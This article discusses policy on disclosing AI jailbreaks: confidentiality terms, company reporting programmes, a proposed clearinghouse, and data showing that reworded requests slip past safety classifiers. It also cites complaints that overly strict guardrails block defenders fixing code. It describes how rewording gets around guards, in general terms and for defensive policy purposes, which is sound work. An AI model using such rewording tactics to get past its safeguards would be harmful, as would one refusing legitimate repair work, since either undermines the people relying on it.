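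One study found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. To report weapons-related jailbreaks, researchers must join a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement, which can prevent them from discussing even problems the company has fixed. The agreements also leave unclear whether researchers may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The developers grade the reports themselves, though they have a reason to play down embarrassing findings.

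There is good reason to keep a single-query jailbreak secret, because a published prompt is ready to use, while someone who reads about a software flaw often still has to write a program to exploit it. Anyone who copies the prompt can get an answer before the provider has finished reproducing the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They want researchers to be able to tell governments and other affected developers immediately, and to describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed.

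Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5 cybersecurity jailbreaks is close to this. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other developers about it, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay for reports, and it covers only one kind of harm.

Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. *Rapid Response* supports the claim that such fixes can be made quickly, but doesn't show that they last. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's more important objection is that the buttons let a user report a bad answer but not explain the method that produced it.

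For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected developer at once and publish how long repairs take. Software security has had a similar body, CERT/CC, since 1988. CNAS would instead have two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, receive and reproduce reports. Either arrangement could reduce how long a prompt keeps working on several companies' models, since each company would otherwise have to discover it separately.

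### When a new wording reopens the gap

Before the repair, Moussouris wrote that the behaviour in the Amazon report "cannot meaningfully be fixed". Anthropic says its classifier blocks the technique over 99% of the time. Both claims can be true, because Anthropic's figure covers only the technique in the report, and the company gives no figure for other ways of asking. Moussouris argues that the requests worked because they were defensive, and that a model must recognise what is wrong with code to repair it well.

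As with the inverted question, the permitted task contains the forbidden one. Anthropic intends Fable 5 to fix simple or already identified vulnerabilities but not to find ones that other models would miss. A classifier has to predict from a repair request which of these the model will do. A stricter classifier catches more new wordings but also stops more programmers from fixing their software. In a later article, Moussouris complains of "trigger-happy guardrails" that obstruct defenders.

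The library would face the same choice. If it blocked only the exact request for a contrasting review, readers could still ask for a spoiler-filled letter to the publisher, but blocking every request that mentions spoilers would stop people from learning how to avoid them.

A change of wording can make a guard much less effective. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of plain harmful requests but only 50%, 20% and 12% of those in three jailbreak formats that were new to it. Training on variants narrows this gap but does not close it. In Peng and colleagues' test, the share of the original attack success that remained after such training was 16 times as large for altered forms as for familiar ones.

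A patch can still be worthwhile if finding the next wording takes long enough. Suppose a new wording first succeeds L days after each fix, on average, and the provider needs R days from that first success to close it. The service is then open for a share of the time equal to

R / (R + L).

With a one-day repair, the share is about 3% if attackers need 30 days to find a new wording, and 50% if they need one day. A patch that covers only one sentence keeps L short, because a small change may get around it. An attacker who keeps the new wording private makes R longer, since the provider can't start a repair until somebody notices.
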